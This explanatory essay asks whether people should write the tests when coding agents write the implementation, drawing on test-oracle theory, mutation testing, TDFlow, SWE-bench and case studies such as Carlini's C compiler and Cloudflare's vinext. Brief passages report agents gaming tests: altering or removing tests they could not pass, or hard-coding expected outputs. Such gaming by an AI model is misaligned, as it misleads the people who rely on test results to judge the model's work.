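# Should humans write the tests when AI models write the code?

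## What does a test check, and who can write it?

A software test is a small program that runs another program on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers keep a program's tests in a test suite and run the suite after each change, so that a test fails if the change breaks existing behaviour. The code being tested is called the implementation. For most of the history of programming, people wrote both the tests and the implementation. Coding agents, which are AI models that read, edit and run code over many steps with little human input, can now write either one. Some developers and researchers therefore propose that people write only the tests and leave the implementation to the model. Whether that makes sense depends on what a test can establish and how its author knows the right result.

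Take an online shop with the rule that orders of 50 or more ship free, while smaller orders pay a fee of 5. The rule is a specification: a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what the software should do. Someone turns it into three lines of code:

```
if total > 50:
    return 0
return 5
```

The first line compares the order's total with 50. If the total is larger, the second line sets the fee to 0; otherwise the third line sets it to 5. The sign ">" means "more than", so the code charges the fee on an order of exactly 50, which breaks the rule. The corrected code uses ">=", meaning "at least", in the first line. Both versions set the right fee for every other order.

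*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of tests that involve large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI model behind coding agents). It divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. For the shop, the input might be an order of 50 and the output a fee of 5, when the fee should have been 0. The oracle is usually one line of code, called an assertion, that compares the output with an expected value, here 0. The first three parts are usually easy to set up, but whoever writes the test also needs a source for the expected value.

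### The oracle problem

Running code shows what it does but not what it should do. Anyone can give the shop's program an order of 50 and see a fee of 5, but they can't tell from the result whether the shop wanted that fee. The difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge an output is called the oracle problem. The term "test oracle" goes back to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In the standard survey of the subject, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues observe that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but none of those advances settled how to check the outputs. They conclude that where no automatic method is adequate, the final source of the answer is a person, who may know informal expectations and norms or have specialist knowledge.

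A test does not need a complete account of correct behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only an answer to whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given version of the software. Engineers can dispute even that answer, because one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. Two people at the shop could agree on the rule and still disagree about an order of 52 with a discount of 4.

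Testers often check a result without knowing the exact answer. Elaine Weyuker argued in 1980 that a full oracle seldom exists in practice and that testers rely on partial ones, as Kaner recounts in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A tester can reject 7,000,000 as the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 without doing the multiplication. Similarly, a tester who hasn't read the shop's rule could reject a shipping fee of minus 3, but would have no reason to object to a fee of 5 on an order of 50, so this partial oracle would miss the fault.

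Kaner describes two errors that follow from trusting an oracle too far. A miss is a wrong result that the tester accepts, and a false alarm is a right result that the tester rejects. Barr and colleagues give the same idea a formal shape. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts a behaviour a, and let G(a) mean that the behaviour really is correct. Then:

- The oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
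- The oracle is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything correct.

An oracle that misses a failure is unsound, and one that raises a false alarm is incomplete. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete, and G itself is unknowable except in the most trivial cases. An oracle can miss a failure even when checking a simple sum. In an example that Kaner takes from the tester Doug Hoffman, a program correctly returns 4 for 2 + 2 but takes ten hours to do it.

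How far to trust an oracle therefore depends on its source. Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven sources that one could point to when defending a verdict. For the shop, a tester could point to the written rule, a ruling from the manager, an earlier version of the program, or a second program written separately for the same purpose. A model might base its verdict only on what it learned in training about how shops usually work. Almost anyone would accept a crash as evidence of a fault. Finally, a tester could point to the current code. This is the weakest source for finding existing faults, because an oracle based on the current code catches later changes to the program but accepts any fault already in it.

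Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 35 rely mainly on the written description, 17 on the code or its existing tests, and 17 on the model's own knowledge. The difference is easy to overlook because two identical assertions can rest on different sources. Pike (2026), in *Link: Test Coverage Won't Save You*, quotes Jenn Cooper, chief technology officer of the software company Forestwalk: "Tests verify that code does what it did before." For Cooper, whether the earlier behaviour was right is a separate question. Her description fits tests whose expected values come from the code, but a test whose expected value comes from the shop's rule can also check whether the behaviour is right.

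### Four tests of one rule

Suppose the shop's suite contains four tests.

- An order of 50 ships free. The author took this from the rule.
- An order of 50 pays a fee of 5. The author ran the faulty code, saw a 5 and wrote it down as the expected value.
- An order of 80 ships free.
- An order of 20 ships free. The author made a mistake, since the rule gives free shipping only from 50.

On the faulty code, the test at 80 and the test that copies the code's behaviour at 50 pass, while the test from the rule at 50 and the mistaken test at 20 fail. When a programmer replaces ">" with ">=", the test at 80 still passes and the test at 20 still fails, but at 50 the test from the rule now passes and the test from the code now fails. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) name these four combinations of results before and after a change in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression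 Testing*, a study of how model-written tests affect a project over time.

| | Passes on the corrected code | Fails on the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the faulty code** | Fault-revealing: an order of 50 ships free | Invalid: an order of 20 ships free |
| **Passes on the faulty code** | Weak: an order of 80 ships free | Fault-enforcing: an order of 50 pays a fee |

A test is weak only relative to a particular fault. The test at 80 passes whether the code uses ">" or ">=", but it would fail if a later change removed free shipping altogether, so it is worth keeping.

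The fault-enforcing test is more harmful than it looks because it produces both of Kaner's errors. It passes while the fault is present, which is a miss, and fails once somebody repairs the fault, which is a false alarm. The programmer who makes the right correction then has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong, and someone in a hurry could easily undo the correction.

The table also requires the corrected code, which the shop does not have when it first runs its tests. The programmer sees only whether each test passes or fails on the current code. Two tests pass, and the results don't show which is weak and which enforces the fault. Two tests fail, one because it detects the fault and the other because the test itself is wrong. Somebody has to go back to the rule to tell them apart. If a team simply deleted every failing test, it would lose the only test that reveals the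 fault, and the fault-enforcing test would remain.

### How to measure a test suite

The oldest habit in judging a suite is to count how much of the code it runs.

Line coverage = lines of code that the tests run ÷ all lines of code

The test at 80 runs two of the three lines of the shop's code, so coverage is 67%. If we add a test that an order of 20 is charged the fee, as the rule requires, the third line runs too and coverage rises to 100%. Both tests pass, but the fault remains because neither test tries an order of exactly 50. Coverage would also stay at 100% if somebody deleted both assertions, even though the tests would then check nothing.

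The security company Trail of Bits wrote in *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) that coverage "measures execution, not verification". Its example is a serious vulnerability in Arkis, a financial protocol, that would have let attackers drain funds. Coverage figures had not revealed it, and Trail of Bits found it by mutation testing. In this method, a tool makes copies of the software, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite "kills" a mutant when at least one test fails on it.

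Mutation score = mutants that make at least one test fail ÷ all mutants

We can make four mutants of the shop's corrected code. One changes ">=" back to ">", one raises the threshold from 50 to 60, one reverses the comparison so that small orders ship free, and one sets the ordinary fee to 0. The suite with 100% coverage, which checks that an order of 80 ships free and an order of 20 is charged the fee, kills the reversed comparison and the zero fee. The other two survive, so the score is 50%. Adding a test that an order of 50 ships free kills both and raises the score to 100%.

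Even that figure depends on which mutants somebody chose. A fifth mutant with a threshold of 40 would survive all three tests and lower the score to 80%, and killing it would require a test with an order between 40 and 49. The consultancy Thoughtworks nevertheless gave the method its "Adopt" rating in November 2026, warning that AI-written tests make coverage easier to inflate (*Mutation testing*, 2026).

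A third measure concerns the tests that are themselves wrong.

Validity rate = tests that pass on an implementation taken to be correct ÷ all tests

Of the shop's original four tests, the two in the left-hand column of the table pass on the corrected code, so the validity rate is 2/4, or 50%. Which tests count as valid depends on which code is taken to be correct. If the shop used its faulty code as the standard, the rate would still be 50%, but the fault-enforcing test would count as valid and the fault-revealing test would not.

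Invalid tests can inflate a mutation score. Adding the mistaken test, in which an order of 20 ships free, to the two-test suite raises its score from 50% to 100% without improving the suite. The test fails on the two surviving mutants because it fails on almost any reasonable version of the program. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for model-written test suites, avoids this by removing every test that fails on the reference implementation before running the mutants. It also runs each suite three times on that implementation and drops tests whose results vary. A suite can still have a perfect validity rate and a poor mutation score, as the test at 80 would on its own.

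### Who writes the tests

Test-driven development (TDD) is the best-known method for deciding when to write a test. The programmer writes a failing test, then just enough code to pass it, then tidies the code, and repeats this in small steps. Kent Beck's *Canon TDD*, a short definition from December 2023, adds a first step, which is to list the cases in which the new behaviour should work. At the shop, writing that list would be the natural time to think of an order of exactly 50. Beck also warns against copying the program's computed values into a test's expected values, which "defeats double checking". The shop's fault-enforcing test came about this way.

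Programmers call a failing test red and a passing one green. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about coding agents, recommends telling them to "Use red/green TDD" to get better results. But TDD sets only the order of the work, not who does each part. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article in a Thoughtworks series on programming with AI, Birgitta Böckeler (2026) describes three ways to divide the work.

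In the first, a person defines the tests and the model writes an implementation that passes them. The person can write the tests as code or describe the scenarios in ordinary language, which the model may first turn into code. That translation is worth checking separately, because a model that turned "50 or more" into a test of an order of 60 would produce a weak test from a correct sentence.

In the second, the model writes a failing test, a person checks whether it tests the wanted behaviour, and the model writes the implementation only after that check. Reading a test is less work than writing one, but the reviewer still has to supply the oracle. Someone who reads "an order of 50 pays a fee" and does not recall that the rule includes "or more" will approve it. A missing test is even harder to spot, because the reviewer sees only the tests that were written.

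In the third, the agent writes failing tests one at a time, writes the code and checks that each test now passes. Böckeler calls this "by far the most common" of the three, though a small experiment of hers showed no clear benefit from it. A person influences the oracle here only through the instructions. If the person states the shipping rule exactly, the model can take its expected values from the rule. If the person asks only for "free shipping on large orders", the model has to decide what counts as large, and the same guess can end up in both the code and the tests.

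Researchers also often use human-written tests, hidden from the model, to measure how well it writes code. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and edits the code. Researchers then run hidden tests from the original project on the result. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass after the project's own fix, which makes them fault-revealing in the sense of the table above. The rest pass both before and after that fix, and check that the model has not broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

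OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that some of the tests rejected correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

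## Why would people write only the tests?

In SWE-bench Verified, the tests come from human-run projects and the model writes the fix. Some developers want to build software this way every day, except that the model would see the tests and run them as it works.

In *The tests are the code now*, Turnbull (2026) compares this arrangement to compiling. A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run, and hardly anyone reads its output. For Turnbull, the tests are the source code, the coding agent is the compiler, and the implementation is a black box. When the program does something wrong, the programmer concludes that a test was missing and adds it.

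Dave Farley, a long-standing advocate of TDD, made a similar proposal in a keynote summarised by the XP Unconference (2025). People would use the vocabulary of the business to write acceptance tests, which check the whole system from the outside. An adapter would translate each phrase into actions on the software, so the same test could run on a single function or in a web browser. Someone at the shop would write "an order of 50 ships free", and that line would stay the same however the model built the checkout.

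Both proposals come close to claiming that people should write only the tests. A weaker claim is that people should decide the expected results. Someone at the shop must decide that an order of 50 ships free, but a model may turn that decision into a test. Even Turnbull allows that people might not write the tests directly, as long as they pay close attention to them.

Kent Beck's own practice fits the weak claim better. In *Augmented Coding*, he describes spending about four weeks with an agent on a library for B+ trees, a data structure that databases use to keep records in order. His standing instructions told the agent to follow TDD, taking each test from a list. So the agent typed both the tests and the code, while Beck watched and steered, for example by asking for a test that added the keys in reverse order. He intervened this much because his first two attempts had grown so complicated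 that the agent stalled. He was pleased with the library's correctness and speed, but less so with the quality of its code.

### The argument

Put together, the advocates' reasons make an argument with five premises:

1. Models produce more code than people can read.
2. A test states what someone wants in a form that a machine can check.
3. A test is shorter than the code it constrains, and easier to judge.
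4. A human author brings an understanding of the task that did not come from the model.
5. Writing a test forces a person to decide what they want.

Therefore people should write the tests and leave the implementation to the model. Premise 1 is the reason to stop reading all the code, premises 2 and 3 are reasons to rely on tests instead, and premises 4 and 5 are reasons for a person to write them.

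### More code than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. The developers used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, but the company's logs don't record which model each developer used.

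He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after that developer began using the tools. To account for general trends, they also looked at coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as many pull requests at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

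The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many, and the median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
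| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. These trends come from one company, with no comparison group, and that company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its spending on it. They are still good evidence that reviewers there could not keep up.

They are weaker evidence that the unread code did harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, although this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. The company responded by handing most of the review to AI as well, not by having people write the tests.

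Human review had problems before agents arrived. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, a post sponsored by the maker of an AI review tool, Beck admits he has approved changes he had no time to understand. Mark Seemann, a programmer who thinks TDD should be the norm, wrote on blog.ploeh.dk in January 2026 that he has often read code, judged it correct and later found defects in it. He still favours review, but only as a concentrated effort.

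Premise 1 could be false for a small program, or for a team that limits how much code its agents produce. People could then check the code itself, and tests would be one safeguard among several.

### Can tests stand in for the code?

A machine can run a test thousands of times without anyone having to interpret the results, which makes tests convenient for an agent that works alone. But each test checks only the inputs it tries. *Why TDD Is Not the Answer in the AI Era* (2026), an essay against having people write tests for AI-written code, gives the example of a test that an administrator can open the administration panel, which would pass even if the function gave everyone access to everything.

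The essay argues that a human developer would also check the user's permissions and whether the session had expired, because that developer will have to maintain the code and answer for its failures. A model working only to pass a test has no such reason to check them. More tests would rule out this shortcut, but each further concern, such as security or simultaneous users, multiplies the number of tests needed. The essay therefore recommends that people write general rules that any implementation must obey, rather than long lists of examples.

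Turnbull expects more from the model. He thinks a prompt alone gets a plausible solution that is about 90% correct, since nobody has to explain to a model what a login screen does. People can then add tests for the details they care about, starting with the most important. The disagreement is about how models fill the gaps between tests. If they fill them sensibly, a modest suite is enough. If they write any code that passes, premise 2 is true of each test but not of the suite as a complete statement of what people want. People would then have to supply something besides tests. That would defeat the strong claim but not the weak one, because a general rule also settles which results are correct.

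Premise 3 combines two ideas, and the evidence for them differs. Tests do seem easier to judge. The shop's manager could confirm that an order of 50 ships free without knowing how the code works it out. In the o11ycast interview *Augmented Coding with Kent Beck*, Beck said he could type a variation on an existing test in Rust or Swift, although he had never learned either language. Martin Alderson, a developer who used to be sceptical of TDD, now reads an agent's changes to the tests before the implementation. In *Turns out I was wrong about TDD*, he says this also shows him quickly whether the agent has removed a test it could not pass.

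However, tests are often no shorter than the code they check. Birgitta Böckeler's experiment for *TDD inside the agent loop* included six versions of one medium-sized program, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests were longer than the implementation in every version, from 360 lines against 348 at the closest to 881 against 497 at the widest. A person might have written shorter tests, but even the shop's three lines of code needed three tests to specify one threshold. If people must write or read more lines of tests than of code, they have replaced a backlog of code with a backlog of tests. They would do better to check a short list of expected results and let a model write the test code around it.

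### What a person adds

Seemann mainly objects that model-written tests can become a "ceremony" that looks like checking but provides little evidence. He treats a test as a small experiment. A new test for a feature that does not exist yet should fail, and seeing it fail gives the programmer some reason to think it can detect a fault. When a model writes tests for finished code and they all pass immediately, nobody has seen them fail. Seemann suggests briefly sabotaging the code to check that a test fails, then restoring it.

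He would also accept a model that follows TDD if a person reviews each test, sees it fail, and confirms that the model did not change the test to make it pass. He objects to a fast loop in which a person sees only the test results change from red to green. His other suggestion is that people write the tests and ask the model for the implementation, which is the division of labour in the strong claim.

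A failing test is only part of the evidence, though, because the shop's mistaken test would fail too, and only someone who knows the rule can see why. In a piece published by Aviator, a software-tools company, Farley asks more broadly what people are "bringing to the party" if AI writes both the code and the tests.

Swizec Teller, a software engineer and author, gives an example in *Why you shouldn't use AI to write your tests*. The coding assistant Copilot read a function he had written to reformat text and produced the same test he had planned to write. He saw little value in it. If the function does not do what the programmer intended, he wrote, "the bug now exists in both places," because the test confirms the mistake.

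Premise 4 fails if the human author has no better source than the model. A programmer who has never seen the shipping rule, or who accepts the model's suggested result without thinking, adds nothing by typing the test. The premise is also weaker if the model can read the written rule.

Premise 5 concerns people who have not yet made up their minds. The programmer Dave Thomas argues in *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* (2025) that this is normal because "people don't know what they want". He compares AI coding with the software projects of the 1970s to 1990s, in which one group wrote a specification and passed it to the next, and small misunderstandings grew at each step. He replies "Have you gone mad??" to the suggestion that the AI could write the tests too.

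Writing a test exposes this kind of vagueness early, because nobody can turn "free shipping on large orders" into a test without choosing a number. Böckeler values TDD partly for this friction, which disappears when an agent writes the test at the same moment it plans the code. In theory, people do this thinking when they write the agent's instructions instead, but she knows of no comparable method for working through instructions in small steps.

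Thomas's history is also evidence against the strong claim, if that claim means writing the whole test suite in advance. The projects he describes suffered because people made detailed decisions too early, and his remedy was to take small steps and learn from each result. Someone who writes a hundred tests before seeing any working software could make the same mistake.

A person may also get the benefit without writing test code. Teller finds that thinking about how he will know the code works makes him notice unusual cases, and that a bulleted list of test cases is enough. If he is right, premise 5 supports the weak claim that people should decide on the results. If neither tests nor lists make people think harder, the only remaining reason to involve them is their independent knowledge.

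### The case for letting models write the tests

The simplest objection to the strong claim is that people won't write the tests. Seemann calls his own proposal "probably unrealistic" because most people dislike writing tests. In *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng explains that he never adopted TDD because writing tests can be so much work. He now favours having AI write them, since AI is good at it.

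Ng does not assume that agents are reliable. His teams' agents have introduced faults that took people weeks to find, opened a security hole by making password resets easier, and altered tests to make them easier to pass. He responds by putting more automated tests where a fault would do the most harm. He rarely asks for extensive tests of what appears on a web page, because people notice faults there and can fix them easily. He gives priority to components deep in the system, where a fault may surface only months later, after other software depends on them.

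Alderson changed his mind because an agent can write tests in seconds. He used to see little point in spending hours on tests for a feature that the team might delete if users rejected it. Now even his simple hobby projects have more than 1,000 tests. When he finds a bug, he has the agent explain why the suite missed it and add tests for that case, which he often wouldn't have had time to do on earlier projects.

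We should therefore compare an agent's tests with those people actually write, rather than those they would write with unlimited patience. Suppose a careful programmer writes ten good tests for the shop, while an agent writes 300, of which a third are useless. The agent's suite still has 200 useful tests and will probably catch many faults that the programmer never thought of. More tests do little, however, against a misunderstanding that they all share. If the agent has misread "50 or more" as "more than 50", none of the 300 will reveal the fault at exactly 50.

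Tests that are easy to generate can also take a lot of work to maintain. *The High Cost of Free Testing* warns that models often write tests that copy exactly what the code does. These tests fail when somebody reorganises the code or edits a line of text, even if the software still behaves correctly, and someone has to deal with the failures.

Teller later came to value model-written tests after a difficult case. He knew that his function for listing overdue packages across several time zones was broken, but he could not reproduce the fault, so he asked Cursor to write tests. They exposed two bugs at once. Teller did not believe them and spent hours looking for errors in the tests before he accepted that the code was wrong. A few of the tests did contain small mistakes, which he had the model correct.

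This is one programmer's experience with one function, but it is consistent with Teller's earlier objection to tests that take their expected results from the code. This time the model based its tests on the code's comments, which described what the function was meant to do. Although Teller did not write the tests, they had a source other than the code's behaviour.

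## How well do models build software when the tests are supplied?

If people write only the tests, models must be able to turn those tests into working code. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) measured how often its system could do this on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 real issues. Given the tests that the benchmark normally hides, the system solved 94.3% of the issues. When it had to write its own tests from the issue description, it solved 68.0%, though the paper elsewhere gives this figure as 69.8% without explaining the difference.

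GPT-5 wrote the fixes in both cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests in the second. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better at both jobs. The gap between the figures is more useful here than either one alone, because it suggests the system was better at satisfying tests than at working out what they should be.

### How TDFlow works

TDFlow divides each repair among several sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with one job and a few tools each. The loop goes like this:

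1. TDFlow runs the tests that should pass after the fix and collects their error messages.
2. One sub-agent reads the issue, the failing tests and the project's files, and proposes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. It can search and view files but cannot change them or run commands.
3. If the patch does not fit the files, a second sub-agent corrects its placement without altering the new code.
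4. TDFlow runs all the tests on the patched code, including those that passed before.
5. For each test that still fails, another sub-agent steps through the program in a debugger and writes a report on the cause.
6. The first sub-agent receives these reports along with all its earlier attempts, and proposes a new patch to the original code.

The loop stops when a patch passes every test, or after ten rounds. If no patch has passed them all by then, TDFlow submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking any old ones.

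This structure accounts for part of the success. Han and colleagues also compared five systems on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues. All five used GPT-4.1 and were given the tests. TDFlow solved 88.8% of the issues, the next best system solved 61.0%, and the other three solved between 47% and 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the debugging sub-agents lowered TDFlow's result from 94.3% to 87.2%. So with 2025 models, good tests did not guarantee a solution, and much depended on how the system used them.

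TDFlow could not run 45 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, because it needs to run and debug each test separately and some projects don't allow that. On SWE-bench Lite, the researchers left such issues out of the total. If they also did so on Verified, counting the 45 as failures would lower the score from 94.3% to about 86%, still well above 68%.

### Good tests or human tests?

The result directly supports the division of labour. When given the tests, TDFlow nearly always found code that passed them, at about $1 per issue, compared with about $4 when it also wrote the tests. Much of the extra money was spent trying to satisfy generated tests that did not capture the problem. TDFlow never changes a test once the loop has begun, so a mistaken test misdirects every later round. Han and colleagues conclude that people should write the tests and models should write code that passes them.

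But model-written tests worked almost as well as human-written ones when they captured the problem. The researchers ran each generated test on the project before and after its official fix to see whether it revealed the fault. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the issues for which every generated test revealed it.

The 93.3% is subject to a selection effect, because the issues for which Claude wrote only good tests were probably the clearer and easier ones. Still, the finding fits the weak claim, that people should decide the expected results, better than the strong one. It is a reason to make sure the tests are right, whether a person or a model writes them.

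Test gaming, or making tests pass without doing the task they are meant to check, could have inflated the scores. For example, a model could write code that returns the expected value only for the exact input in the test. Three programmers inspected all 800 runs across both benchmarks and found 7 cases of gaming, which the researchers counted as failures. The researchers had designed TDFlow to prevent gaming, for instance by blocking any patch that touched the test folders, so the low rate cannot be assumed to hold for agents with more freedom.

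### The supplied tests were also the grading tests

A more serious problem with comparing 94.3% and 68.0% is that the tests TDFlow received also decided whether it had succeeded. It could run them after each attempt and keep trying until they passed. In the other condition, it had to pass tests it had never seen.

Suppose an issue at the online shop reads "tell customers when shipping is free", and the project's test checks for the exact words "Free delivery". A model that sees only the issue might display "Free shipping", which would meet the request but fail the test. A model that also sees the test would copy its wording. Some of the 26-point gap could come from details that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI's finding that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions makes this more likely.

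This is partly a benefit for someone who plans to write the tests, because they can use tests to give the model such details. But it also means that the 94.3% measures how often GPT-5 could make a known set of tests pass, not how the code would behave on inputs that those tests leave out. The 93.3% result is better evidence of that behavior, because the system had not seen the grading tests in those runs.

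SWE-bench also takes its tests from the same pull request as the project's own fix, so the developers who wrote them generally knew what a solution looked like. Someone who writes tests before any solution exists knows less. A cleaner experiment would have people write new tests from each issue, give those tests to the model, and grade its code with a separate set.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluator METR, comes closer to this and covers whole programs. A model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and some of the tests, without seeing the source code. It can also run the original on any input to see the output. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average. The new program must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test, including the hidden ones, so a model that only hard-coded the visible answers would fail.

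Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions still failed one of 2,001 tests, on an obscure command for editing dates, so they did not count as solved under the benchmark's rule. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score in the first published results, 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

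The models may have seen the source code of these programs in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they had memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't explain all of the results. The successes show that code written against visible tests can also pass hidden ones. However, the models could also run the original program to check any case they were unsure of, so they weren't relying on the tests alone.

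### A C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a larger project in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000.

Carlini specified the goal and some features of the design, but left the details to the agents. Each agent chose its own next task and merged its work into the shared code. Carlini put most of his own effort into finding good compiler test suites, writing scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, watching for the agents' mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. He also had to adapt the tests to the agents. For example, he kept the printed output short, and he let an agent run a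 random 1% or 10% of the suite because it would otherwise spend hours running tests. He thinks the checks have to be "nearly perfect", or the model will solve the wrong problem.

Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile. This worked until they reached the kernel of the Linux operating system. Compiling the kernel is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work.

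Carlini solved this with GCC, a free C compiler in use since the 1980s. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it didn't, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Each agent could then look for a different fault in a different group of files.

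The finished compiler built a working Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL, the video tool FFmpeg and the game *Doom*. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture" tests. These were its main shortcomings:

- It could not produce small enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its output was over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so it called GCC for that stage.
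- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had faults. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- It failed to build some projects.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- New features and repairs often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini's attempts to fix several of these limitations did not fully succeed.

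A test that checks only a program's output passes no matter how slowly the program runs, so a compiler can score 99% and still be a poor choice for everyday use. In Carlini's earlier attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini warns that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

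The last shortcoming on the list is a problem for the idea that the implementation can remain a black box. Even if people don't need to read the code, the agents do, and they struggled to extend what they had written. Carlini thought the code's quality was reasonable, but well below what an expert Rust programmer would produce.

### HTML parsers

Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* describes how Emil Stenström used coding agents to build JustHTML, an HTML parser in Python. He chose the project because thorough tests already existed. An HTML parser works out the structure of a web page from its code. Much of the difficulty lies in pages with errors, which all browsers should interpret in the same way.

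The agent's first version passed fewer than 1% of html5lib-tests, a public collection of thousands of test cases. Stenström had the agent work through the failures until it passed about 30%, then reorganised the code. It eventually reached 100%, which he credits largely to the release of Claude Sonnet 3.7. The code was too slow, so he threw it away and started again, this time with the agent consulting html5ever, an existing parser in Rust. The new version also went from under 1% to 100%. By his count, no other parser he tried passed 90% of the tests. The project took a couple of months of his spare time.

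Stenström says he still doesn't know how to solve the hard problems his parser solves. He reviewed the code as it went in, made design decisions and objected when something looked wrong, but he did not understand every algorithm. This is good evidence for the part of the strong claim that says a person with the right tests can get correct behaviour from code they could not have written.

Stenström also had the agent delete any code that the tests never ran, reasoning that they covered everything important. This shortened one central component from 786 lines to 453. He then worried that he had removed too much, and he could not tell from the suite alone whether the deleted lines mattered, so he asked for a fuzzer, a program that generates random and often broken input. The fuzzer broke the parser, even though the parser passed every test. The agent fixed each case and added a test for it,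 until the parser got through 3 million generated pages without a crash.

In December 2025, Willison repeated the exercise in about four hours with eight short prompts, doing other things for part of that time (Willison, 2025, *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*). The agent wrote 9,000 lines of JavaScript that passed about 9,000 tests from the same collection. The task was much easier than Stenström's because the agent had a finished parser to translate as well as the tests. Other developers used the collection for agent-written parsers in OCaml and Swift (Willison, 2025, *swift-justhtml*).

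### Next.js and the rules that nobody wrote down

Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare, which competes with Vercel in hosting websites, wanted a version that would run more easily on its own servers, and had already tried and failed to build one. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Faulkner directed Claude to write such a version, called vinext, in February 2026 for about $1,100.

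Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with the model. He then gave it one task at a time, and it wrote the code and tests, taking many of the tests from the Next.js suite. If the tests passed, he merged the change. He had to correct the model regularly, because it sometimes wrote plausible code that did not match how Next.js behaves. After a week, vinext had more than 2,000 tests and covered 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers. Cloudflare called it experimental, although at least one customer was already using it on a public site.

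Security researchers found serious faults in vinext almost at once. Pedhapati and Jaiswal ran their company's automated scanner on it and confirmed 24 findings by hand, a few of which concerned only code quality (*Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*). In the worst case, one visitor could receive another's data when both used a site at the same moment. The tests had sent only one request at a time. Guillermo Rauch (rauchg), Vercel's chief executive, announced seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical.

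Both reports come from parties with something to gain, since one sells security scans and the other sells a rival product. But Cloudflare did repair the faults. One involved a Next.js rule against storing a response for general reuse when the request carries login details. The Next.js developers had added the rule after problems on real websites. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, it appeared in no document or test, so an agent working from the documentation and tests could not have learned it from them.

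A rebuild can also avoid the original's mistakes. When researchers disclosed a new set of flaws in Next.js in May 2026, none affected the latest release of vinext, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026). This is a small advantage, but it doesn't make up for the rules vinext lacks. Next.js had collected years of corrections, and its test suite contained only some of them.

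### A game without tests

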